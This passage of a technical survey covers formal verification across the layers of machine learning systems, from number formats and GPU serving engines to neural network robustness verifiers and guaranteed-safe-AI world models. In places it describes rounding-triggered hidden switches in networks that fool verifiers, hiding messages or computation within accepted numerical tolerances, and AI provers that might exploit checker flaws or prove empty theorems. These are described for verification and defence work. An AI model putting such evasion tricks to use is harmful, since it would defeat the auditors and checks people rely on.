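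Published results have had this problem too. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (about 13%) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem in the paper.

xv6 came close to a similar failure. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the work was finished. It replied that the crash-safety theorem was empty. The theorem assumed that every reboot started with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about files that users had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. Agents do not always take the easy way out, however. Succinct found that when a mistake had weakened a theorem, Claude still proved the stronger version that the paper claimed.

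People can guard against these errors by reading only the definitions that the final theorem depends on. For xv6's console theorem, that means reading 4,627 lines plus a processor model of about 21,000 lines, instead of 1.6 million. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but says the label "formally verified" gives him little confidence in a system, because people mean such different things by it.

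Proof checkers can also be wrong. In August 2026, Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Such flaws are more worrying with AI provers than with human ones, because agents make so many attempts that they could exploit a flaw without anyone intending it. Running several independent checkers reduces the risk. Six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Novaknown. The xv6 proofs have now passed both Rocq and Lean. Moving them between the two also exposed an error in the tool that translates the processor model into Lean. In an expression like "A and B", the model should skip B when A is false, but the Lean version ran both.

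Even a sound checker guarantees nothing about the unverified software that a verified program depends on. A post on kirancodes.me describes Claude running 16 fuzzers in parallel overnight on a compression library verified in Lean. The fuzzers exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's run-time system, which the library's proofs did not cover.

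## Which parts of a machine learning system have something stable to verify against?

AI provers have made proofs much easier to write, but every proof still needs a specification. Five layers contribute to a language model's answer. A chip does the arithmetic. A compiler and a library of small programs turn the model's operations into instructions for the chip. Serving software decides which requests to process together and what to keep in memory. The trained function, fixed by billions of numbers called weights, scores every possible next token. The last layer is the system's behaviour in use, such as giving medical advice or editing files. The first three layers resemble systems that people have already verified, but nobody can state mathematically most of what people want from the last two.

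### Number formats and chips

IEEE 754's 32-bit numbers have kept their meaning since 1985. Neural networks mostly use numbers with fewer bits, which take less memory and let a chip process more of them at once. IEEE 754 gained a 16-bit format in 2008, but many models instead use bfloat16, a Google format with the range of a 32-bit number but less precision. In 2023 an industry group, the Open Compute Project, published 8-bit formats and a family of formats that goes down to four bits. Nvidia, the main maker of machine learning chips, has since added its own 4-bit format.

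This turnover is only a small obstacle to proof. An 8-bit format has at most 256 values, so its definition is short, and an engineer can test an operation on every pair of values, at most 65,536 of them. The larger problem is the matrix unit, the part of the chip that multiplies and adds many numbers in one instruction. Nvidia's documentation for PTX, the low-level language of its chips, doesn't specify the order of those additions or how they are rounded. Anyone verifying a matrix unit from the outside therefore lacks the kind of rule Intel's verifiers had, that every result must be right to the last digit. Researchers have worked out some of the rounding by experiment.

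Memory is also hard to specify. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and a memory model defines which values a thread may read while others are writing. Nvidia's researchers published a formal memory model for PTX in 2019 and had to extend it in 2022 to cover new kinds of memory access. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), still lists such models as a research problem and says that instruction sets are usually defined in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

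### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Between about 67 million and 134 million, it can therefore represent only multiples of 8. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives a result that rounds back to 100,000,000, so the order of the steps changes the answer:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can change the result, even when every step is correctly rounded. GPU programs constantly reorder sums because they get much of their speed from splitting a long sum into parts and adding the parts at the same time. A fast implementation therefore cannot match a simple reference program bit for bit unless the specification fixes the order of the additions. Otherwise, the specification has to allow a tolerance.

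A tolerance can come from a standard result in numerical analysis. If a program adds n numbers in any order, its error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. In the example, this comes to 2 · 2⁻²⁴ · 200,000,001, or about 24. The exact answer is 1, so both 0 and 1 are acceptable, but so is 20. The example is extreme because two large numbers cancel out. Still, a tolerance loose enough to prove can also be loose enough to admit real bugs.

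Limiting the error in each score also doesn't guarantee the same text. Suppose the system always picks the token with the highest score, and each score may be wrong by up to ε. The choice is certain only if the best token leads by more than 2ε. If the top scores are 10.00 and 9.99 and ε is 0.01, either token could be picked, and the text that follows depends on which one is.

How much this matters depends on who is checking. *TOPLOC* describes a way to check that a company is running the model it promised, by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. The check tolerates reordered sums and different types of GPU, yet in tests it caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* considers a more determined adversary, who could hide messages or unreported computation within the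 differences that an auditor accepts. It finds that common serving software gives exactly repeatable results if the auditor knows enough about how the original run was executed. The auditor can then demand an exact match without the operator having to slow the system down.

### Compilers and GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads run at once, and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. Many GPU kernels perform operations with short, old definitions, such as matrix multiplication.

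Two standards define whole sets of these operations. ONNX, introduced in 2017, is a file format for exchanging models. StableHLO is used to pass models from the frameworks people write them in to the compilers that prepare them for a chip. Both standards keep growing, but ONNX numbers its sets of operations so that an old file keeps its meaning, and StableHLO offers five years of backward compatibility. Their definitions are mostly in English. StableHLO also does not fix how the additions in a sum are grouped, so two compilers can both follow the standard and produce different numbers.

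Model files are also a security risk. *AI Security at Scale*, a talk by Keys and Yuen, explains that a file's offsets and shapes eventually become memory addresses and loop limits. Fields that are each valid alone can together make the program access the wrong memory. The talk covers such flaws in several widely used systems, including tools for ONNX. Proofs like those for the 123 open-source libraries could rule out these errors without anyone having to define what the network should compute.

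Donaldson and colleagues had a similarly modest aim with GPUVerify, a tool published in 2012. It tries to prove that a GPU kernel has no data races. In a data race, two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes newer tools that go further. ProofWright also checks what a generated GPU kernel computes. Volta compares an optimised GPU kernel with a simple reference version, treating all numbers as exact real numbers. Reordering a sum then makes no difference, so Volta can accept a correct optimisation without needing a tolerance. However, its proofs do not establish how far rounding moves the actual result.

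Researchers have also built verified compilers and formal models of networks in proof assistants, on a smaller scale. ATL (2022) is a small language for array calculations in Rocq, with proofs that its optimisations preserve a program's meaning. Certigrad (2017), a system in Lean, came with a proof that, on average, it computes the right quantities for training a network. That proof also used real numbers, while the running program used floating-point ones. TorchLean (2026) narrows the gap between the two with a Lean model of 32-bit arithmetic. None of these systems replaces the large compilers that most machine learning engineers use.

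### Keystone and the serving layer

The most ambitious plan is Keystone, a project of Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build serving software with machine-checked proofs. Donaldson, one of its leaders, worries that an attacker could shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on, or that one customer's data could leak to another whose requests run on the same GPU.

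He also thinks the target has an unusually clean specification for such a large system. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Serving software uses many tricks to compute that function quickly for thousands of customers, and Keystone aims to prove that the fast version refines the original function. This would be the same kind of proof as those for CompCert and seL4.

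ARIA funds the project. Its call offered each team roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million and planned eight-week work cycles. In each cycle, a team builds and proves a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week on review. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. The programme runs from September 2026 to November 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight projects sharing £22 million. Keystone has only just begun, and Donaldson's account of it contains plans but no results.

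### A verified serving engine

Qin and colleagues at Duke University have already proved a weaker property, that their serving engine, Vosti, is deterministic. If the model, hardware and software stay the same, two requests with the same prompt and random state get bit-for-bit identical scores, whatever else the server is doing.

Ordinary engines don't guarantee this. They process requests in batches, split long prompts into chunks and cache each token's intermediate results. GPU kernels often split a sum differently depending on the batch size, so one customer's scores can depend on how many others are online.

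Two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, have special modes to prevent such differences. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations. Three matched in every comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 model, but all four had mismatches with Google's Gemma 3. One vLLM configuration matched in 242 of 296 comparisons when only the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the engine split the prompt differently. These mismatches may not be bugs, because the modes don't guarantee full determinism. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models.

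One of the proof's two parts covers the engine and treats every GPU operation as an unknown function that always gives the same result for the same request. Its central invariant is that each cached entry equals what the engine would compute afresh from the same tokens, so reusing an entry can't change a score. To preserve the invariant, the engine compares the tokens themselves before reusing an entry, because two different prompts could share a hash, and it never overwrites an entry shared between requests.

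The other part justifies the assumption about GPU operations. In a matrix multiplication, each token has its own row, and the result for that row depends only on the row and the weights. An automatic tool compares a run on many tokens with a run on one, using an SMT solver to help show that both runs combine the same numbers in the same order for the chosen row. The proof assumes only that the matrix unit rounds the same way in both runs, so it doesn't require the missing specification of how the unit rounds. This method works only for comparing a program with itself.

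Vosti's abstract specification has 168 lines, with another 708 for assumptions about GPU kernels and other outside code. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, a lower ratio of proof to code than seL4's. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special modes, but more slowly than either engine's ordinary mode. The slowdown from a fixed order may be shrinking, since *Detent* (2026) describes a system that removes the effect of batches at close to normal speed.

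Determinism doesn't guarantee correctness. An engine that gave every token a score of zero would satisfy the definition, and so would one that never answered. The proof also relies on an unverified compiler, an unverified GPU and the tool that checks the GPU kernels, and it covers only one GPU at a time. It doesn't cover timing either. Qin and colleagues cite an attack, PromptPeek, that reconstructs other users' prompts from the order in which a server with a shared cache handles requests. As with the sealed bids, the prompts leak even though every output is correct.

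Their work also exposes a weakness in Keystone's simple specification. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts, so a crowded batch can change how the model treats a given token. The next token then depends on other customers' requests as well as on the weights and the preceding tokens. Keystone can avoid this by choosing models without such limits, but it can't prove the specification for models that have them.

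Customers may also want evidence about a single answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that the model produced a given response. This resembles translation validation, which checks each compilation instead of the compiler. Such proofs have been slow to produce. An earlier system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion weights, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). The same survey found only one check that customers can run without the company's help. That check, which compares samples of the service's output with samples from the genuine model, typically detected tampering about 77% of the time.

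### The trained function and its behaviour

A trained network is a precisely defined function, so people can prove theorems about it, but they usually lack a definition of the right answer. Nobody can write a formula for which images show a pedestrian, which is largely why people train networks for such tasks. One narrow exception is local robustness, which requires only that small changes to an input leave the answer the same.

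New weights also define a new function. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 3.2 two months later, and a theorem about one network does not carry over to its successor. The serving layer doesn't have this problem, because Vosti's engine proof does not use the weights' values.

Behaviour in use is harder still to specify, because it involves people and events outside the computer. One of ARIA's example projects avoids this difficulty by verifying the software around the model. Every output, including commands to other programs, would have to go through a fixed series of checks before taking effect. The proof would show that no output can skip a check, but not that the checks catch everything harmful.

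### Where each layer first falls short

For each part of the system, the table gives the first of the checklist's eight conditions that fails. It separates number formats from the rest of the chip because their prospects are so different.

| Layer | What a specification would state | Has it settled? | First condition to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | The value of every bit pattern and the rounding of each basic operation | Yes for 32 bits; the smallest formats are still changing | None |
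| Matrix units and GPU memory | The exact result of each instruction and what each thread may read | No | Specification |
| Compilers and GPU kernels | The result of each operation, with a tolerance or a fixed order | Mostly, apart from rounding | Semantics |
| Serving software | Each request gets the scores the model would give it alone | Yes for ordinary transformers | Rate of change |
| Trained function | The right answer to every input | No, apart from narrow properties | Specification |
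| Behaviour in use | Which effects on the world are acceptable | No | Specification |

The entry for serving software assumes that verifiers take the GPU kernels' behaviour as given, as the proof of Vosti's engine does. A proof that extended down to the chip would fail earlier because it would have no formal semantics to work from.

Whether serving software changes too fast to verify is a close call. Transformers date from 2017, and their central operation, attention, is still in use. Attention lets each token use information from earlier ones, and Vosti's proof already covers a common variant that limits each token to the most recent ones. But special modes for removing batch effects went from a blog post to several production systems in under a year, and some newer models replace ordinary attention with linear attention. AI agents can keep up with mechanical changes, as they did for xv6,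 but developing a new invariant is much slower work. Linear attention would require one because it condenses all earlier tokens into one running summary, while Vosti's invariant is about separate cached entries.

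## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Automatic tools can prove that a trained network keeps giving the same answer when an input changes slightly. They can also prove that the answers of a few small networks with a clearly defined job follow a stated rule. The largest network in the tools' main annual competition has 138 million weights, whereas the largest open language models have about a trillion.

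### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input x if no input within a chosen distance ε of x changes its answer:

for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

Researchers usually measure distance as the largest change to any single number in the input. For a picture whose brightness values run from 0 to 255, ε might be 2, so each value can independently rise or fall by up to 2. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values. With five possible settings for each, it has about 10²¹⁴⁷ neighbours, far too many to test.

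Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written max(0, z). If we knew which units were on (with a positive sum) and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. Checking is difficult because a unit can be on for some inputs in the neighbourhood and off for others.

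*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking exactly whether a ReLU network satisfies a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but nobody knows whether any method can always find one efficiently when one exists. Such a method could also be used to solve a huge range of other hard problems efficiently.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small piece of network computes

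1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))

If at least one of a clause's three inputs is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause's result is 1. Otherwise the result is 0. The network represents "not p" as 1 − p. It adds the results for all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A method that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value could therefore also decide quickly whether all the clauses in any such puzzle can be satisfied at once.

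### The aircraft networks

Networks used in practice may be easier to verify than the hardest cases. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks needed less than 3 MB and were a possible replacement for a table of more than 2 GB. Each network had five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and five outputs, which scored four possible turns and "clear of conflict". Each had 300 hidden units, all ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

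The researchers could specify more than robustness because they knew many of the correct answers from the table and the system's purpose. For example, Reluplex proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It found an input on which one network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the network was to be retrained to correct it.

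These proofs were slow. Proving one property, about distant, slower aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. The time also depended on the size of the neighbourhood, ε. At one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and four hours for ε = 0.1.

### Bounding the output

Newer tools avoid much of the search by calculating a range that must contain the output. This is bound propagation. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6:

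- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y is always above 0.7. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. This gives a lower bound on y of 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since this range includes values below 0.7, the proof fails.

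The range is too wide because intervals ignore the fact that h₁ and h₂ share their inputs. For y to be 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in h₁ and 1.1 in h₂ at the same time. A better method keeps the linear terms:

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

Now y lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which proves the property.

### Splitting into cases

In that example both units are always on. Suppose instead that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, like x₂, and that we want to prove y is above 0.75. The first unit is still always on, but x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the second unit may be on or off, and no single linear formula describes its output exactly.

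The tool can replace the unit with a straight line that is never below it. The line through the two end points gives h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, and therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

The right-hand side is at least 0.7. This is a correct bound, but it isn't high enough. The tool therefore splits the problem in two:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit is on and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8.
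- If x₁ < x₂, the unit is off and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.8.

The property holds in both cases, so the proof is complete. This method is called branch-and-bound. When the bound for a case is still too weak, the tool splits that case on another undecided unit. Splitting on n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Usually far fewer are needed, because fixing one unit often narrows the ranges enough to settle others. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the rest.

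*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tightened the bounds for each case. Earlier bound propagation did not use the condition that defined a case. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, for instance, it would still have allowed x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6. Handling these conditions exactly required linear programming, which is slower and runs poorly on GPUs. Beta-CROWN adds each condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier and tunes the multipliers to make the bound as tight as possible. This was up to a thousand times faster than methods based on linear programming.

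### The 2026 competition

Beta-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the latest VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, and each tool ran on a single rented machine. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

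That share is somewhat flattering, because 1,080 of the questions concerned very small sentence classifiers. Without them it would be 91%. Results varied widely between kinds of network:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit per question | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
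| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu question within the time limit of about two minutes, although some of the same properties had taken Reluplex hours or days. The tools are fully automatic, so a developer who retrains a network can run them again. This is an advantage over handwritten kernel proofs, which people have to repair when the kernel changes.

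The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The 18 questions about VGG-16 covered changes ranging from a single pixel to slight changes in all 150,528 input values, and the winner proved the property in every case. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, but the tools left many questions about them unanswered. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so straight-line bounds fit it less well than they fit a ReLU. The transformer benchmark's designers had also removed the easiest questions, as they had for the two smaller image benchmarks, so the tools would do better on randomly chosen pictures.

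Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 questions and receiving no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI has evidently made it much easier to build a competitive verifier, but Vibecheck uses largely the same techniques as the other verifiers and has similar limits.

### Wrong answers and rounding

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed and that contained deliberately hidden counterexamples.

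These figures may miss some errors. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that demonstrates it. If no tool finds such an input, a false proof can go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the winner proved 123. ACT's results may be correct, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers had also removed properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

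Only a few benchmarks have known answers. One encodes 3-SAT problems as networks, much as the proof that network verification is NP-complete does. Some researchers are working on verifiers that output a proof for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually. Until then, the verifier is part of the trusted computing base.

Floating-point arithmetic can make it unclear which answer is correct. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the network rounds when it runs. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output shows a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points,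 but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The published totals do not separate rounding errors from other bugs.

Rounding is more dangerous if the network's supplier is dishonest. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but contain a hidden switch triggered by rounding. For example, the sum (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a network containing it can give different answers depending on the precision used. Other switches depend on the order in which numbers are added. Every verifier they tested failed to give correct bounds for the deployed networks.

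A network built without malicious intent is unlikely to contain such a switch, and rounding should matter only when two scores are almost equal. But a buyer who relies on a proof to accept an untrusted network needs the proof to cover the arithmetic of the deployed system. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests modelling that arithmetic faithfully or using quantised networks that avoid floating point.

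### Language models

A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. It is also a transformer, and the winner left 77 of 200 questions unanswered on the small vision transformers, which had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. Their designers had also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method tested on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it succeeded on 40% of 50 samples. A success isn't quite a proof, because the method depends on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 gave a success rate of 54% but let through some wrong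 results. With a factor of 2, 450 checks using random samples and deliberate attacks found no wrong results.

Such a small neighbourhood almost certainly contains no other real text, because changing even one word moves the numbers much further. Users care about different wordings of a request, and there are too many to list. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside, may have to try every one. The paper recommends proving properties for sets of texts with a simple structure, such as those that follow a small grammar. This could work for short commands in a fixed format, but ordinary conversation has no such grammar.

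### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, they calculate bounds on the network's output across a neighbourhood of each training example, then adjust the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds as well as the output at the example itself. This favours networks whose bounds are tight.

Training networks this way makes them less accurate. The competition included six such networks, and their designer tested each on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves local robustness. For each setting, the table shows the network with the higher certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small pictures, and TinyImageNet has 200.

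| Images and distance ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Ordinary training easily exceeds 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training a network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in every pixel, which people barely notice, lowers its accuracy by more than a third. Even then, only about a third of images have a guarantee against such changes.

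Part of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy may be due to slow verifiers. A wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images. If the network is robust on all of those, its true robust accuracy is almost 75%. Faster verifiers could confirm that, but they can't recover the accuracy lost in training.

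### Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer, without analysing the network itself. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. If the original picture changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one. The most common answer therefore can't change until the picture has changed by a certain amount.

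Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer has probability p, where p is above one half. The answer then stays the same within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a fraction p of the probability below it. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. Here distance means ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

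Nobody can calculate p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%.

Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size or design, which no exact verifier does. However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the user has to run the network many times for each answer. The guaranteed radius also covers only very small changes when they are spread across the whole image. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half the scale, but a change spread evenly over 150,528 values can alter each by only a third of one step out of 255.

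### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind to shorten proofs. They trained tiny transformers to output the largest number in a short list. The right answer to this task is exactly defined, so they could prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible lists. Such a bound is much more informative than a proof of local robustness.

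The obvious way to prove that the network finds the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes about 17 million runs, and each extra position multiplies the count by 64. Knowing how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose it gives the most attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A program can compare the attention given to each pair of numbers, which takes only 64 × 64 comparisons, and check the copying separately. It then has to prove a limit on how much the rest of the network could change the result.

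Gross and colleagues found that a more accurate explanation gave a better bound for the same amount of computation, so the proofs also tested the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method mainly as a way to test explanations and cites two follow-up projects, including one by Wu and colleagues on small networks trained on algebraic operations.

Proofs are hard to extend to larger networks mainly because the explanation of a network is incomplete. The proof has to assume that every unexplained part behaves as badly as possible, and these assumptions accumulate until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical behavior instead, but the result would be an estimate rather than a proof. Their networks had a single layer of attention and none of the feed-forward layers that contain most of the weights in an ordinary language model. Gross and colleagues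 also did not manage to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

### Robust around a wrong answer

Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer to all inputs near a given one, but it doesn't require that answer to be correct. A network that mistakes a picture of a stop sign for a speed limit sign is provably robust around that picture if it makes the same mistake on every nearby picture, and a network that gives the same answer to every input is robust everywhere.

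Certified accuracy excludes these cases by counting only correct answers, but this requires someone to label each test picture. It also guarantees nothing about new pictures. A new photograph of a stop sign will differ from every test picture by much more than two brightness steps per pixel, so none of the proofs will cover it.

No useful classifier can be robust at every possible picture. A series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If the network were robust to such changes at every picture along the way, its answer would never change, and it would call the dog a cat. A specification would therefore have to state where the network may be fragile.

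Distances between pixel values are also a crude measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. Snow or a sticker on a sign changes some pixels a great deal without changing what the sign means. Some benchmarks use more natural changes. One uses pictures from a moving camera, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 questions, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The winner solved all 72 questions, but the proofs cover only slanted digits the second network can produce.

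The ACAS Xu theorems are more useful because people could specify the right advice for whole ranges of encounters. But each theorem concerns a single piece of advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that an aircraft following the advice throughout an encounter avoids a collision.

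## Can a proof cover what an AI system does in the world?

Proving that a collision-avoidance network keeps aircraft apart requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft move when they follow its advice, as well as a description of the network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", so people could demand a safety proof for every action an AI system recommends. Such proofs are realistic for a physical plant with a few measurable quantities, but nobody has a model that could support one for a system whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

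### Three components and a water tank

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named the approach guaranteed safe AI and divided it into three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

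Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and has learned to pump when electricity is cheap. Let h be the water level in metres. In one minute the pump can raise the level by any amount u from 0 to 0.5, while the town's use lowers it by w. The world model is

h′ = h + u − w, where 0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.3

and h′ is the level a minute later. The model doesn't predict how much water people will use. It only limits the amount, and the proof has to cover every value within the limits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

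The specification is that the level always stays between 2 and 8 metres. The verifier has to show that a level in this range will still be in range a minute later. The lowest possible next level is h + u − 0.3 and the highest is h + u − 0.1, so the network must always choose a u that satisfies

2.3 − h ≤ u ≤ 8.1 − h

At 8 metres, for example, it may add no more than 0.1. Automatic tools can easily check this condition for a small network at every level from 2 to 8 metres. If it holds, the same kind of invariant argument as in the kernel proofs shows that the level stays in range for ever. But the theorem is about the equation, so it no longer applies if a water main bursts and drains a metre a minute.

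Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch much harder applications:

| Application | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | The vehicle, other road users, the weather and people's preferences | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for a backup system |
| DNA synthesis | How molecular structure relates to disease | Reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or poison |
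| Medical adviser | The human body and the environmental causes of disease | Correct diagnoses and effective treatments |

These are plans, not results. The medical adviser's specification is also little more than a statement of what everyone would like.

### What the critics doubt

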